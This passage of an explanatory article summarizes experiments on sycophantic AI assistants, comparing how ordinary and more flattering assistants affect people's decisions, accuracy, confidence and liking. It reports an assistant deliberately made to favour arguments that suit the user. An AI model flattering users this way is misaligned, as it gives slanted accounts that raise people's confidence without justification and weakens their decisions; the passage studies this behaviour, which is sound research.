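Even so, the chats moved people away from their first leanings. The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. For example, if people who leaned towards keeping their money gave a stranger $2 on average and people who leaned towards sharing gave $6, the gap would be $4. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among people who talked to the ordinary assistant than among people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to grow.

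A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since someone whose first leaning was right could be worse off for moving away from it. But on tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. Confidence rose by a similar amount (0.12) on matters of preference, where there is no way to tell whether the increase was justified.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Results from the more sycophantic version support this. That version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that suited the user, but the gap between people after chatting with it was about the same as without AI (p = 0.34). Sycophancy therefore reduced the benefit, but even this exaggerated version didn't push people further apart.

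This differs from the number puzzle partly because the assistant could contribute more. In the puzzle, players learned only from the sequences they saw, so if those were a biased selection, they had little else to go on. In these decisions, an assistant that mostly agreed could still explain how to work out a probability or mention a drawback the user had missed. No assistant in the study had the role of objecting, so the study can't show whether a more critical one would have helped more.

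The findings on preference also seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the agreeable assistant, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable, with only weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). But the two experiments compared different levels of agreement. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues' agreeable model endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and people preferred it to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary level of agreement with a higher one. They suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, which would explain both results. If so, developers would have little reason to make assistants either more flattering or more critical.

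People can like an accurate assistant more than an inaccurate one if they find out whether it was right. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the accurate and inaccurate assistants disagreed with students equally often. Students who learned the correct answers rated the accurate assistant as more likeable and more reliable. Those who didn't learn them showed no clear difference on either rating.
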